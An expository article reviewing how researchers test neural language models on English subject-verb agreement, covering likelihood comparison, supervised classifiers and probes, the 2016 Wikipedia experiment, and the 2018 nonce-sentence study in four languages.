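# Subject-Verb Agreement as a Test of Syntax in Neural Networks: Comparing Probabilities and Training Classifiers

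## The agreement rule and the two ways of testing a network on it

Subject-verb agreement is the rule of English grammar that a present-tense verb must be singular or plural to match its subject, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". Since 2016 it has been a standard test of what neural networks learn about grammar. The subject can stand many words away from its verb, with other nouns in between, so finding it seems to require knowing how the words of a sentence group into phrases. The networks receive a sentence as a string of words with no grammatical analysis, and researchers want to know whether they learn this grouping anyway or only a shortcut that works on most sentences. Some researchers compare the probabilities that a network gives to the right and wrong verb forms. Others train a network, or a small classifier attached to one, on labels such as singular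 and plural.

### The hierarchical rule and its linear rivals

The usual example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), which began the current line of experiments. The subject is the whole phrase "the keys to the cabinet". Every such phrase has a head, the noun that determines its grammatical behaviour, and here the head is "keys". "Cabinet" is part of a modifier and does not affect the form of the verb. The hierarchical rule is that the verb agrees with the head noun of the subject phrase, wherever that noun stands in the sentence.

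A linear rule instead picks its noun by position, such as "agree with the most recent noun" or "agree with the first noun of the sentence". In "The key is on the table", only one noun precedes the verb, so every rule gives the same answer. Linzen and Baroni (2020) point out in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* that in the overwhelming majority of English sentences, the head of the subject is also the most recent noun before the verb. A network that had learned only to agree with the most recent noun would therefore score very well on a random sample of text.

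A sentence can distinguish the agreement rule from the nearest-noun rule if it contains an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb whose number is the opposite of the subject's. "Cabinet" is an attractor in the example above. If the intervening noun has the same number as the subject, the nearest-noun rule also gives the right answer. An attractor doesn't rule out every linear rule, however. In the example, "keys" is the first noun as well as the head, so a first-noun rule would also succeed. Ruling out that rule takes a sentence that opens with some other noun, such as a possessor.

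| Words before the verb | Nearest noun | First noun | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key | singular | singular | singular |
| The soils in the floodwaters | plural | plural | plural |
| The keys to the cabinet | singular | plural | plural |
| The elves' house with the tiny windows | plural | plural | singular |

Attractors also make error rates easier to interpret. If the last noun before the verb is an attractor, the nearest-noun rule is always wrong, guessing is wrong half the time, and the hierarchical rule is never wrong. If a network's error rate on such sentences is well above one half, the attractor is leading it to the wrong verb form. Harder cases also occur in natural text, but they are rare. Linzen and colleagues quote a Wikipedia sentence about "the ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive", in which three plural nouns stand between "ratio" and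 its verb "is".

### Why linguists treat agreement as evidence for structure

In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Noam Chomsky used dependencies between separated words to argue that no machine with a fixed number of internal states can generate all the sentences of English and only those. Such a machine moves from one state to the next and emits a word at each step. One of his examples is "The man who said that S is arriving today", where S stands for any declarative sentence. "Man" and "is" depend on each other across S, and S may itself be a sentence of the same form, with another sentence inside it. Suppose the machine has produced m subjects, each singular or plural, but not yet their verbs. It must distinguish 2ᵐ combinations of singular and plural, which takes at least 2ᵐ states. English grammar sets no upper limit on m, so no fixed number of states is enough.

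This proof depends on unlimited nesting, so it does not imply that a network will fail on ordinary text, where clauses rarely nest more than once or twice. Chomsky conceded that a finite-state grammar is possible if nesting is limited, but said it would be too complex to be useful.

Adger (2015) gives a more direct argument about agreement in *Syntax*. In "The girls from Paris are singing", the verb agrees with "girls" even though the singular noun "Paris" is right beside it and can take a singular verb, as in "Paris is beautiful". According to Adger, no known language has a general rule that would make the verb agree with "Paris" in the first sentence. Speakers sometimes make that mistake, and agreement systems change easily over time, so if agreement were based on word order, languages ought to drift towards agreement with the adjacent noun, but they do not. Adger concludes that human learners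 have a bias towards structural conditions and against conditions on surface order. Linzen and colleagues note that languages such as Slovenian allow agreement with the nearest constituent in certain cases, but these exceptions do not amount to a general rule of adjacency.

*Structures, Not Strings* (Everaert, Huybregts, Chomsky and colleagues, 2015) extends the point well beyond agreement. "The book I bought did not appeal to anybody" is grammatical, but "The book I did not buy appealed to anybody" is not. "Not" comes before "anybody" in both, so order cannot explain the difference. In the second sentence, "not" cannot license "anybody" because it is inside the clause that modifies "book". The paper argues that children acquire such constraints with the help of innate, language-specific structure, and that statistics over word strings will not yield them.

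That last claim is why a network's handling of verb forms matters to linguistics. Standard networks have no phrase structure built in. If one learns the hierarchical rule from text alone, a learner does not need an inborn preference for structure, at least for this rule. A failure would prove less, because it could come from that network's size, design or training text.

People are not a perfect standard of comparison either. In 1991 the psychologists Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller asked participants to repeat the beginning of a sentence and then finish it. Nicol, Barss and Barker (2016), in *Minimal Interference from Possessor Phrases in the Production of Subject-Verb Agreement*, report that people produced errors such as "The key to the cabinets were shiny", but that "The keys to the cabinet" did not lead to errors at the same rate. If speakers simply forgot the subject and used the nearest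 noun, they would make errors equally often in both cases. One common explanation is that the singular is the default form and the plural is a mark added to it, which speakers can mistakenly apply to the verb.

Sentence structure also affects the errors people make. Nicol and colleagues report an experiment in which "The helicopter for the flights over the canyon" drew substantially more errors than "The helicopter for the flight over the canyons", even though the plural noun in the second is next to the verb. In another English experiment they describe, speakers made errors after about 15% of beginnings like "The bill from the accountants". So a network that sometimes makes errors on sentences with attractors does not necessarily follow a linear rule, and judging whether it does requires looking at how often it makes errors and on which sentences.

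### Language models, LSTMs and transformers

A language model is a network trained to predict words from their context. The most common kind receives the first words of a sentence and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary as the next one. Training on a large body of text adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The text has no labels for subjects, verbs or plurals. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers also learned in training, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Some other models learn to fill a gap in the middle of a sentence from the words on both sides.

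An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network: it takes in a sentence one word at a time and carries a running memory from each word to the next. In the simplest recurrent network, as Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, set it out, the state after word i is

hᵢ = tanh(W_h hᵢ₋₁ + W_w wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the vector of the new word, hᵢ₋₁ the previous state, W_h and W_w two tables of learned weights, and tanh a function that squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. An LSTM adds learned gates that control how much of the old memory survives each step and how much of the new word enters it. Everything that the network retains of "The keys to the cabinet" has to fit into the state it has reached after "cabinet". To get "are" right it must have stored the plural at "keys" and kept it intact while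 a singular noun went by.

A transformer relates words through attention instead of a running memory. At each position, the network computes a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and the weights depend on the words there and on what the network learned in training. A left-to-right transformer predicts the verb from the position of "cabinet", which can draw directly on the position of "keys". Distance therefore matters less than it does for an LSTM, and the difficulty lies in giving "keys" more weight than other nouns that are equally within reach. The first agreement experiments used LSTMs, but virtually all modern language models are transformers (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*).

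### Likelihood comparison

A language model does not announce whether a sentence is grammatical, but it does supply probabilities, and a likelihood comparison puts these to use. In the version of Linzen and colleagues, the model receives the words before the verb, and the experimenter checks whether

P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet).

The model counts as right on a sentence if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, and its accuracy is the share of sentences it gets right. Suppose a sentence needs "are" rather than "is", and the model gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" 0.04, with the remaining 0.90 spread over "were", "in", "and" and all other possible next words. The model is right on this sentence, and the size of the margin doesn't affect its score.

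The second version compares whole sentences. A left-to-right model assigns a sentence the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

The experimenter computes this for both members of a minimal pair, two sentences that differ by one change that makes one of them ungrammatical, and counts the model as right if the grammatical one comes out higher. In "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here", the first five words contribute the same factor to both products, so they cancel, but the words after the verb do not. For example, take the invented figures from above and two more invented ones, a probability for "here" of 0.01 after "are" and 0.02 after "is". The grammatical sentence then gets 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006 and the ungrammatical one 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008, each times the shared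 factor. The model is therefore right when only the verbs are compared but wrong when the whole sentences are.

Neither comparison is right for every case. Comparing probabilities at the verb isolates the choice that the agreement rule governs, but it requires two sentences that differ only in a single known word and have the same context before it. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences works wherever the difference falls, but the result also reflects anything else that affects the probability of the words.

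Chomsky would have objected to both methods. In the 1956 paper he argued that the frequency of a string has no general relation to its grammaticality. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although an English speaker of the time would have encountered neither. A minimal pair answers part of this objection because it tests only which of two near-identical sentences is more probable. Word frequency can still skew the result. A model that always gave "is" more probability than "are" would be right on every singular subject, so a fair test set needs plural subjects too.

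A likelihood comparison measures which form a model favours after learning only to predict words. It uses no labels, and it examines the same output that the model uses to produce text.

### Direct classification

Direct classification brings labels in, and it takes three forms.

In number prediction, a network trained from scratch receives the words up to the verb and outputs one of two answers, singular or plural. No one has to label the data or identify the subject, because any sentence with a present-tense verb will do and the verb's form in the original text is the answer. Since training adjusts all the weights, including the word vectors, to this one task, the result shows what an architecture can learn when trained specifically on agreement. It does not show that the same architecture would learn agreement from plain text, and in the first comparison of the methods, a language model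 did far worse than networks trained with labels. The task also gives the network the useful information that a verb comes next.

A network trained to label complete sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" gets less help. Linzen and colleagues made the ungrammatical half of their training sentences by flipping the number of the verb. The label comes only at the end of the sentence and does not show where the error is, so the network has to learn that the verb matters and which noun to check it against. This method also tests what an architecture can learn from explicit teaching. The task resembles the acceptability judgments that linguists collect from speakers, but the training differs from how children learn language, since, as Linzen and colleagues remark, people rarely hear ungrammatical sentences labelled as such.

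A probe, or diagnostic classifier, leaves the network alone. The experimenter takes a finished model, typically a language model, fixes its weights, feeds it sentences and records its internal state at some point, say the vector h after "cabinet". A small classifier then learns to predict a label from these recorded vectors. In a simple case it computes

P(plural | h) = σ(v · h + b), with σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ),

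where training sets only the weights v and the constant b. If the classifier is accurate on sentences that played no part in its training, the states contain information about number in a form that a weighted sum can extract. So a probe answers a question about what can be read out of a network's states, and its answer can differ from that of a likelihood comparison on the same model. The plural of "keys" may be there in the vector while the model still gives "is" the higher probability, since nothing in the method guarantees that the network uses what the probe finds.

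## Four training objectives compared: the 2016 Wikipedia experiment

Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million number-prediction problems from Wikipedia, using only sentences shorter than 50 words and picking one verb at random where a sentence had several. They used about 121,500 problems (9%) for training, another 13,500 (1%) to decide when to stop training, and the remaining 1.21 million for testing.

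The 2016 experiment used an unusually large share of its data, 90%, for testing because the informative constructions are rare and a smaller test set would have contained too few of them. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (2018), Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues counted the attractors in the same test set. They found none in 94.7% of the cases, one in 4.3%, and four in 0.05% (561 sentences).

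The network was an LSTM with 50 hidden units, so its final decision relied on a 50-number summary of the words before the verb. Each word had its own learned vector, and the network had no access to spelling, so it could not use the "-s" in "keys". It still learned which nouns were plural. Linzen and colleagues found that the direction in which the learned noun vectors varied most separated singular from plural nouns almost perfectly.

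The vocabulary contained the 10,000 most common words, and part-of-speech tags replaced all others. Noun tags distinguish singular from plural, so about 7% of subjects were already marked for number in the network's input.

For comparison, Linzen and colleagues trained the same kind of LSTM on the nouns alone, in their original order. One of these noun-only baselines received just the common nouns, such as "dogs", and the other also received pronouns and proper nouns. Neither received any verbs, prepositions or words like "that", which provide most of the information about where a phrase begins and what it belongs to.

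### Four ways to train the same LSTM

| Objective | What the network receives | What it has to output | Errors over all test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The keys to the cabinet | singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | The keys to the cabinet [is/are] | singular or plural | 0.8% |
| Grammaticality judgment | The keys to the cabinet are here. | grammatical or ungrammatical | 2.5% |
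| Language modelling | The keys to the cabinet | the next word | 6.78% |

Number prediction and grammaticality judgment work as described earlier. Verb inflection is like number prediction, except that the network also receives the singular form of the upcoming verb and has to choose between, say, "writes" and "write". Linzen and colleagues compare this to a speaker who has chosen a verb and only needs its ending. Knowing the verb could make the task easier without any grammar. In "People from the capital often eat pizza", a network could use word meanings to pick "people" as the subject, since people eat and capitals do not.

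Linzen and colleagues scored the language model by likelihood comparison, using the two forms of whichever verb actually stood in the text.

All four error rates are below 7%, but the task is easy for most sentences. The noun-only baselines had error rates of 4.2% with common nouns and 4.5% with all nouns. A rule that involves no learning does about as well. In *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning*, Enguehard, Goldberg and Linzen (2017) found that copying the number of the last noun gave close to 95% accuracy on a portion of the same corpus. Since 94.7% of the test sentences contain no attractor, a network that was wrong on every sentence with an attractor and right on all the others would have an error rate of 5.3%, lower than the language model's.

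### Sentences with attractors

When no noun stood between subject and verb, the number-prediction network's error rate hardly rose as the gap grew to 15 words, although most training sentences had at most one word in the gap. A noun in the gap with the same grammatical number as the subject raised the error rate only slightly, from 0.4% to 0.7% after singular subjects and from 1% to 1.4% after plural ones.

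When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. The noun-only baselines were wrong on 46.4% (common nouns) and 40% (all nouns) of these sentences.

To test whether the effects of attractors add up, Linzen and colleagues kept only sentences in which all the intervening nouns had the same number. "The roses in the vase by the door are red" has two attractors. They excluded sentences like "The roses in the vase by the chairs are red", because "chairs" agrees with "roses" and could cancel the effect of "vase". Errors rose gradually with each attractor and reached 17.6% at four, while the noun-only baselines had error rates as high as 84%. The baselines had the same architecture and were trained on the same answers, so the difference has to come from the other words in the sentence. The LSTM's gates mattered less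 than one might expect, since a simple recurrent network with as many units made only about twice as many errors at each number of attractors.

The LSTM's good accuracy on sentences with three or four attractors does not by itself establish that it found the subject by its place in the structure. In the slides for their paper, Kuncoro and colleagues point out that the subject is also the first noun in around 80% of the test cases with several attractors. A rule of agreeing with the first noun would therefore be wrong on at most about a fifth of these sentences, close to the LSTM's 17.6% error rate. The noun-only baselines could also have learned this rule but evidently didn't, presumably because it works badly on ordinary sentences that open with some other phrase.

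Relative clauses are more revealing. Linzen and colleagues compare "The landmarks that this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill" with the same sentence without "that". Both versions are hard because the attractor "article" is itself a subject, so agreeing with the most recent subject gives the wrong verb form. Its verb, "lists", is also singular, which adds another misleading cue. Without "that", there is also no word to mark the start of the clause.

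When exactly one attractor and no other noun came between the subject and the verb, the network made 3.2% errors if there was no relative clause, 9.9% if there was one that began with a word like "that", and 25% if that word was missing. Always answering "singular" would have given an error rate only slightly above 25%. A rule of agreeing with the first noun should do no worse when "that" is absent, so the network must have been using such words as cues to structure, and it had few other cues when they were missing.

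Linzen and colleagues read 200 of the 8,890 test sentences that the network got wrong in most of its 20 training runs. Some errors involved compounds, such as "Conservation refugees", after which the network predicted a singular verb. Others involved verbs that look like plural nouns, such as "drives" in "The ship that the player drives has a very high speed". The network predicted a plural verb there, although the sentence contains no plural noun.

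Enguehard and colleagues asked whether LSTMs did poorly on relative clauses because of the network itself or because of the training signal. They first trained an LSTM to give each word a detailed grammatical category, then trained the same network on number prediction. The categories distinguish, for example, verbs that take an object from verbs that do not. The network's accuracy on difficult relative-clause sentences rose from 50.6% to 76.2%. So an LSTM can do considerably better on these sentences than it learns to from number prediction alone, though still far from perfectly.

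### Units that track number

Linzen and colleagues also looked inside the number-prediction network, using sentence beginnings they wrote themselves. One set had beginnings like "The toys of the boy", where the next verb agrees with "toys". The other set replaced "of" with "that", as in "The toys that the boy", where the next verb agrees with "boy". Ten pairs of nouns in every combination of singular and plural gave 40 beginnings of each kind.

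The network got all 40 "of" cases right and made three errors on the "that" cases. This is stronger evidence than the Wikipedia error rates. Because the two nouns differ in number in half of the cases, a rule that picks the nearest noun would get 20 of the 40 "of" cases wrong, and a rule that picks the first noun would get 20 of the 40 "that" cases wrong. The network showed neither pattern of errors, though a crude rule that switches nouns whenever "that" appears would also have avoided both.

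One of the 50 hidden units, Unit 1, followed this switch closely. Its activation tracked the number of the first noun throughout an "of" phrase. It reset at "that" and then tracked the number of the second noun.

A longer beginning broke the pattern. For "The houses of the man from the office across the street", the network correctly predicted a plural verb. With "that" in place of "of", the verb should be singular, to agree with "man". The network predicted a singular at first and then drifted back to the plural as more words came in, and the activation of Unit 1 drifted with it. Three other units behaved differently:

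- Unit 0 kept a stable record of whether the sentence was inside an embedded clause.
- Unit 46 stored the number of the main subject throughout.
- Unit 27 held the number of the most recent noun and reset at the edges of noun phrases.

So the network's state still contained the information needed for the right answer when the network gave the wrong one. Linzen and colleagues rightly say that this analysis only scratches the surface. It relies on plots of activations for a small set of sentences, and they did not alter any unit to test whether the predictions depended on it.

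### More data and more words

In *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, Bernardy and Lappin (2017) repeated the supervised experiment on a much larger scale, with about 24 million examples from another Wikipedia corpus. They used every agreement relation in a sentence instead of one and tested sentences with up to seven attractors. They also kept test sentences in which some intervening nouns agreed with the subject, so their figures for a given number of attractors are not exactly comparable with the 2016 figures.

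LSTMs again learned agreement well, and their accuracy again fell as the number of attractors grew. GRUs, which are simpler gated networks, did about as well. A convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in fixed windows layer by layer, did clearly worse. Training on 50% of the corpus instead of 10% helped a good deal, but training on 90% did not help much more. Adding hidden units helped up to about 450, and going up to 1,350 helped only a little more.

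The effect of vocabulary size surprised the researchers. They trained networks with the 100, 10,000 or 100,000 most common words and replaced every other word with a part-of-speech tag. They had expected the smallest vocabulary to work best, because sentences made mostly of tags show the grammatical pattern directly, with number marked on each noun, and leave out word meanings that might distract from it.

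Training on 100 words and tags worked worst, in both LSTMs and convolutional networks. Expanding the vocabulary to 100,000 words generally improved the LSTM further, but results for the convolutional network were mixed. A network trained on 100 words and tags hardly has to learn which nouns are plural, but it still has to find the subject. It did this less well than a network that also had to learn the number of each noun.

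Bernardy and Lappin offer two explanations. Networks may learn syntactic patterns from the distribution of individual words, which tags discard. A tag for "verb", for example, does not record whether the verb tends to introduce another clause. Or networks may use meaning to decide which noun is likely to govern the verb. The second explanation would be a problem for the whole experiment, because a network could then choose the right form without identifying the subject grammatically. In the verb-inflection task, adding the verb only reduced errors from 0.83% to 0.8%, which is some reason to think that the effect is small, at least for meaning carried by the verb itself, but the meaning of the nouns could still help.

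### The case against word prediction

The language model made eight times as many errors as the number-prediction network over the whole test set, and it did much worse on sentences with attractors. It was wrong on 32.6% of a sample of sentences with one attractor. Kuncoro and colleagues estimated from the 2016 chart that its error rate was roughly 50% with two attractors, 65% with three and 70% with four. Of the four objectives, only language modelling led to worse-than-chance results on the hardest sentences.

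Linzen and colleagues considered whether their language model was too small, since it had to spread probability over 10,000 words with the same 50 units that the other networks used to choose between two answers. To check, they tested a language model that Google researchers had released, which was then the state of the art. It was an LSTM with two layers of 8,192 units and 1.04 billion parameters, almost 2,000 times as many as their own model had. It was trained on a billion words and had a vocabulary of 800,000.

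The Google model took about five seconds to score each sentence, so the experiment used a random sample of 500 for each number of attractors. With one attractor, the Google model was wrong on 28.5% of the sentences and the small model on 32.6%. With more attractors, the Google model still made fewer errors than the small model, but with four it did worse than always answering "singular".

From this they argued by elimination that the training signal was the obstacle. The LSTM architecture can learn agreement, because it did so with labels. Size was not the obstacle, because Google's much larger language model also failed. Lack of text was an unlikely obstacle, because the Google model had trained on several hundred times more data than the number-prediction network. They concluded that predicting words is not sufficient by itself for learning dependencies that rely on structure, and that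 language models that need such dependencies should also receive some direct grammatical training. They also thought the result made the LSTM less plausible as a model of how children learn, since children get little explicit grammatical instruction.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The argument by elimination only works if the networks differed in no important way except the kind of signal, but they differed in much more. The number-prediction network had a binary task, and every input stopped just before a verb, so it didn't have to predict whether a verb came next. It didn't have to model anything else about English either, so all 50 of its units could be used for agreement.

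The other objectives help to separate these advantages. Grammaticality judgment removes the information about where the verb is, and the error rate rose threefold, from 0.83% to 2.5%, which is still well under half of the language model's. The task remains narrow, however, because the only fault in its ungrammatical sentences was the number of a verb, so this network could also ignore everything unrelated to agreement.

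A rough calculation suggests that evidence against the nearest-noun rule was about 22 times rarer for the language model than for the number-prediction network. By Kuncoro and colleagues' count, the training sentences average about 22 words. If each has one relevant verb and, as in the test set, about 5.3% have an attractor, then about one in 19 of the number-prediction network's training examples would count against the rule, compared with about one in 420 of the language model's word predictions. Linzen and colleagues had evidence that such proportions matter. When they trained the number-prediction network only on sentences with at least one intervening noun, its error rate with one attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%, even though it had fewer sentences to learn from. The same change slightly raised errors in grammaticality judgment.

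The language model's task was easier in one respect, because at test time it did not have to pick the verb out of 10,000 words. The experimenters had already chosen the verb and compared only its two forms, so the size of the vocabulary could hurt the model only during training.

Based on the error rates above and the frequency of each number of attractors, sentences with attractors account for only about 2 of the language model's 6.78 percentage points of error. Nearly 5 points must come from sentences with no attractor, where the nearest noun already gives the right answer. Ignorance of the hierarchical rule cannot explain those errors, but poor training can. Linzen and colleagues trained the language model only once because it was slow, while they averaged the other objectives over 10 or 20 runs.

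The first follow-up experiments reached different conclusions. Enguehard and colleagues tested the remedy proposed in the 2016 paper, training one network on both word prediction and number prediction. They again used 50 units, with about 60,000 training sentences that all had at least one noun between subject and verb. Trained on word prediction alone, the network chose the right verb form only slightly more often than chance, and less often than the last-noun rule. When they added number prediction and gave it 100 times the weight of word prediction, the network's word probabilities favoured the right verb form almost as often as its separate number-prediction output did. Fifty units were therefore enough for a language model to rank verb forms correctly, at least when training strongly emphasised number prediction.

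Bernardy and Lappin also trained a language model, with a vocabulary of 100 words plus tags. When scored by comparing the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of the actual verb, it did far better than both the small 2016 model and the Google model, but not as well as their best supervised networks. Summing probability over all singular and all plural verbs gave much weaker results. Bernardy and Lappin note that such a small vocabulary amounts to a degree of supervision, because it forces the model to attend to sequences of grammatical tags. For that reason, this result did not settle the matter either.

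In 2018 several groups overturned the inference by training language models more carefully on word prediction. Kuncoro and colleagues kept the 2016 data, preprocessing and size of 50 units, and searched systematically for good training settings. The error rate with one attractor fell from 32.6% to 8.0%. With four attractors, their 50-unit model still had an error rate of about 35%, but a 150-unit model had 17.6%, the same as the 2016 number-prediction network, and a 350-unit model had 13.8%. Model size therefore mattered mostly on sentences with several attractors.

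Kuncoro and colleagues also re-ran the Google model and got 8.0% errors with one attractor, where Linzen and colleagues had reported 28.5%. Both groups describe sampling 500 sentences per number of attractors and leaving rare words in place, so the procedure does not explain the gap. Whatever the cause, the lower error rate removed the strongest support for the 2016 conclusion. Kuncoro and colleagues suspect that the Google model did worse than their own larger models because it was trained on text from a different domain than the Wikipedia test sentences.

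The retrained models were still being compared with a number-prediction network from 2016 that nobody had tuned as thoroughly. In *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) searched the same range of settings for both objectives on the 2016 data. Their LSTM language model chose the right verb form more often than their LSTM trained on number prediction, reversing the original ranking. They were surprised, and suggested better optimisation as one reason. Another might be that their networks used the same weights to represent input words and to predict output words.

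Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, likewise came close to the supervised 2016 results with a better-tuned LSTM language model. Language models have not fallen far behind supervised training since, and Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes current large language models as better than people at agreement. But the 2018 reruns on the Wikipedia sentences did not settle one of Bernardy and Lappin's questions, because those sentences are meaningful and a language model that predicts every word learns a great deal about which nouns go with which verbs.

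## Sentences stripped of meaning: the 2018 four-language experiment

A language model that gives "bark" a higher probability than "barks" after "dogs in the neighbourhood often" may have identified "dogs" as the subject, or it may have learned only that dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. Gulordava and colleagues use this example to argue that the 2016 experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Bernardy and Lappin's results had also raised this doubt.

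Their solution was the nonce sentence, a grammatical but meaningless sentence in which random words of the same grammatical form replace the content words. The idea goes back to Chomsky, and their example adapts his sentence about colorless green ideas: "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously." Knowing what ideas and chairs usually do doesn't help a model choose between "sleep" and "sleeps". It has to pick "ideas" over "chair" as the subject and recognize that "ideas" is plural.

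### From treebank to nonsense

Gulordava and colleagues extracted their test sentences from treebanks rather than writing them by hand. Treebanks are collections of sentences in which each word is labeled with its part of speech and linked to the word it depends on grammatically. The researchers first collected pairs of linked words, such as a subject noun and its verb, and recorded the parts of speech of the two words and of the main words between them. For example, they recorded "girl the boys like is" as noun–verb–verb, because "like" is the main word of "the boys like". They kept only pairs with at least three words in between.

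They then kept only the patterns in which the two words always agreed in number. This removed verb–object pairs, for example, since any form of a verb can take a singular or a plural object. A pattern also needed at least ten singular and ten plural examples. Because the method didn't rely on a list of each language's agreement rules, it also found agreement between adjectives and nouns, and between two verbs joined by "and".

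The 2018 experiment found 21 agreement patterns in Russian, 18 in Hebrew, 8 in Italian and only 2 in English, which marks number on few words. None of the Russian patterns is subject-verb agreement, because Russian word order is flexible and a noun before a verb need not be its subject. The final test sets had 442 Russian sentences, 373 Hebrew, 119 Italian and 41 English.

For each of these sentences they generated nine nonce variants by replacing the content words and keeping words like "it", "the" and "for". For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Because many English forms can be either a plural noun or a singular verb, they excluded replacements that appeared as a different part of speech more than 10% of the time in the treebank.

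The procedure did not check which verbs take an object, so it produced phrases like "stays the shuttle". Nonce sentences are therefore slightly odd in grammar as well as meaning, and either oddity could cause a drop in accuracy.

The test compared the probabilities a model gave to two forms of the second word of the pair, here "finds" and "find". Neither form was ever the most probable next word in a nonce sentence, since the models gave their highest probabilities to common words that fitted the context. A model was right if it gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one, even when both were improbable.

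### Accuracy in the four languages

For each language, Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTM language models on text from a 90-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They tried 68 combinations of settings and kept the five models with the lowest perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/N), with n = N.

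A model with a perplexity of 50 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words, so lower perplexity is better.

They compared these LSTMs with three simpler methods. One always picks whichever of the two verb forms is more frequent in the training text. Another, a 5-gram model, estimates a word's probability from the four words before it, using counts of short word sequences. The third is an LSTM restricted to windows of five words. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on original sentences and, after the slash, on nonce sentences.

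| | More frequent form | 5-gram counts | LSTM, five-word window | LSTM, whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 54.6 / 54.1 | 63.9 / 52.8 | 81.8 / 78.0 | 92.1 / 85.5 |
| English | 65.9 / 42.5 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 70.2 / 58.2 | 81.0 / 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 67.8 / 63.1 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 90.9 / 77.5 | 94.7 / 80.8 |
| Russian | 60.2 / 54.0 | 73.5 / 56.8 | 91.5 / 85.7 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

On nonce sentences the 5-gram model did about as well as always picking the more frequent form, so memorised word sequences were of almost no use there. The full LSTM was between 6.6 and 13.9 percentage points less accurate on nonce sentences than on the originals, but it still did far better than both. Knowing which subjects usually go with which verbs therefore cannot explain most of its success.

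The result looks less like evidence of long memory when the full LSTM is compared with the five-word LSTM, which came within about three points of it on nonce sentences in Hebrew and Russian. One reason may be that many of the test items are short. If exactly three words separate the two that must agree, all five fit inside the window, and the average gap was only 3.6 words in Hebrew and 4.5 in Italian. Words in the gap can also show which form is correct. In the Italian for "a useless but at least festive and youthful movie", the last adjective has to match "useless", but "festive" is nearer and has the same singular ending. The full LSTM's largest gain over the five-word one, about 16 points, was in English, which has few such endings.

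English was also the hardest language by a wide margin. Gulordava and colleagues suspect that language models learn to track structure less well in English because it has few endings and many ambiguous word forms. *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs* (2019) later supported the part about endings, reporting that agreement is significantly easier to predict, whatever the word order, when nouns carry explicit case marking that shows whether they are subject or object.

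### What 41 English sentences can show

The English test has only 41 original sentences, so each one counts for 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. *Under the Hood* (2018) repeated the test with the released model and reported 78.1% accuracy on original sentences and 70.7% on nonce ones. The 78.1% is 32 correct sentences, about one fewer than the average of the five original models.

The overall English figures also hide opposite results for two patterns. One is subject-verb agreement across an embedded clause, as in "girls who stayed at home were". The other is agreement between two verbs that share a subject, as in "It presents the case … and states".

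| English pattern | Original | Nonce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb, with a clause in between | 89.6% | 68.7% |
| Two verbs joined by a conjunction | 67.5% | 82.5% |

These scores fit the overall ones if about 25 of the 41 sentences belong to the first pattern and 16 to the second. On subject-verb agreement itself, accuracy fell by 21 points when the sentences lost their meaning, three times the drop in the overall English figure. Accuracy on that pattern fell by the same amount in Hebrew, from 86.7% to 65.7%, but barely changed in Italian (93.3% to 92.5%). So in English, the model probably relied a good deal on meaning or familiar word combinations, or else the odd grammar of the nonce sentences lowered its accuracy.

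The rise in the second pattern comes from ambiguous items. In "if you have any questions or need/needs", the supposedly wrong "needs" is grammatical as a noun ("any questions or needs"). Because the replacement procedure avoided ambiguous forms, the nonce versions were a fairer test than the originals.

### People on the same sentences

Gulordava and colleagues gave the entire Italian test set to Italian speakers recruited online. Participants saw each sentence up to the target word and chose the more plausible of its two forms. The researchers mixed in an equal number of other sentences to disguise the purpose. People chose correctly on 94.5% of original and 88.4% of nonce sentences, while the LSTM did so on 92.1% and 85.5%. Accuracy on the nonce sentences was therefore lower by a similar amount for people and the model.

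The model also tended to be more confident on sentences where more people chose correctly. People and the model made some errors for the same obvious reason. In a nonce phrase that translates as "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both tended to attach "pedestrian" to "rules", which is a sensible reading even though the original sentence had a different structure.

Other experiments have found clear weaknesses in LSTMs, including on agreement inside nested clauses. Linzen and Baroni therefore argue that if an LSTM nearly matches people on a test, the test probably doesn't require the full grammatical ability that people are supposed to have.

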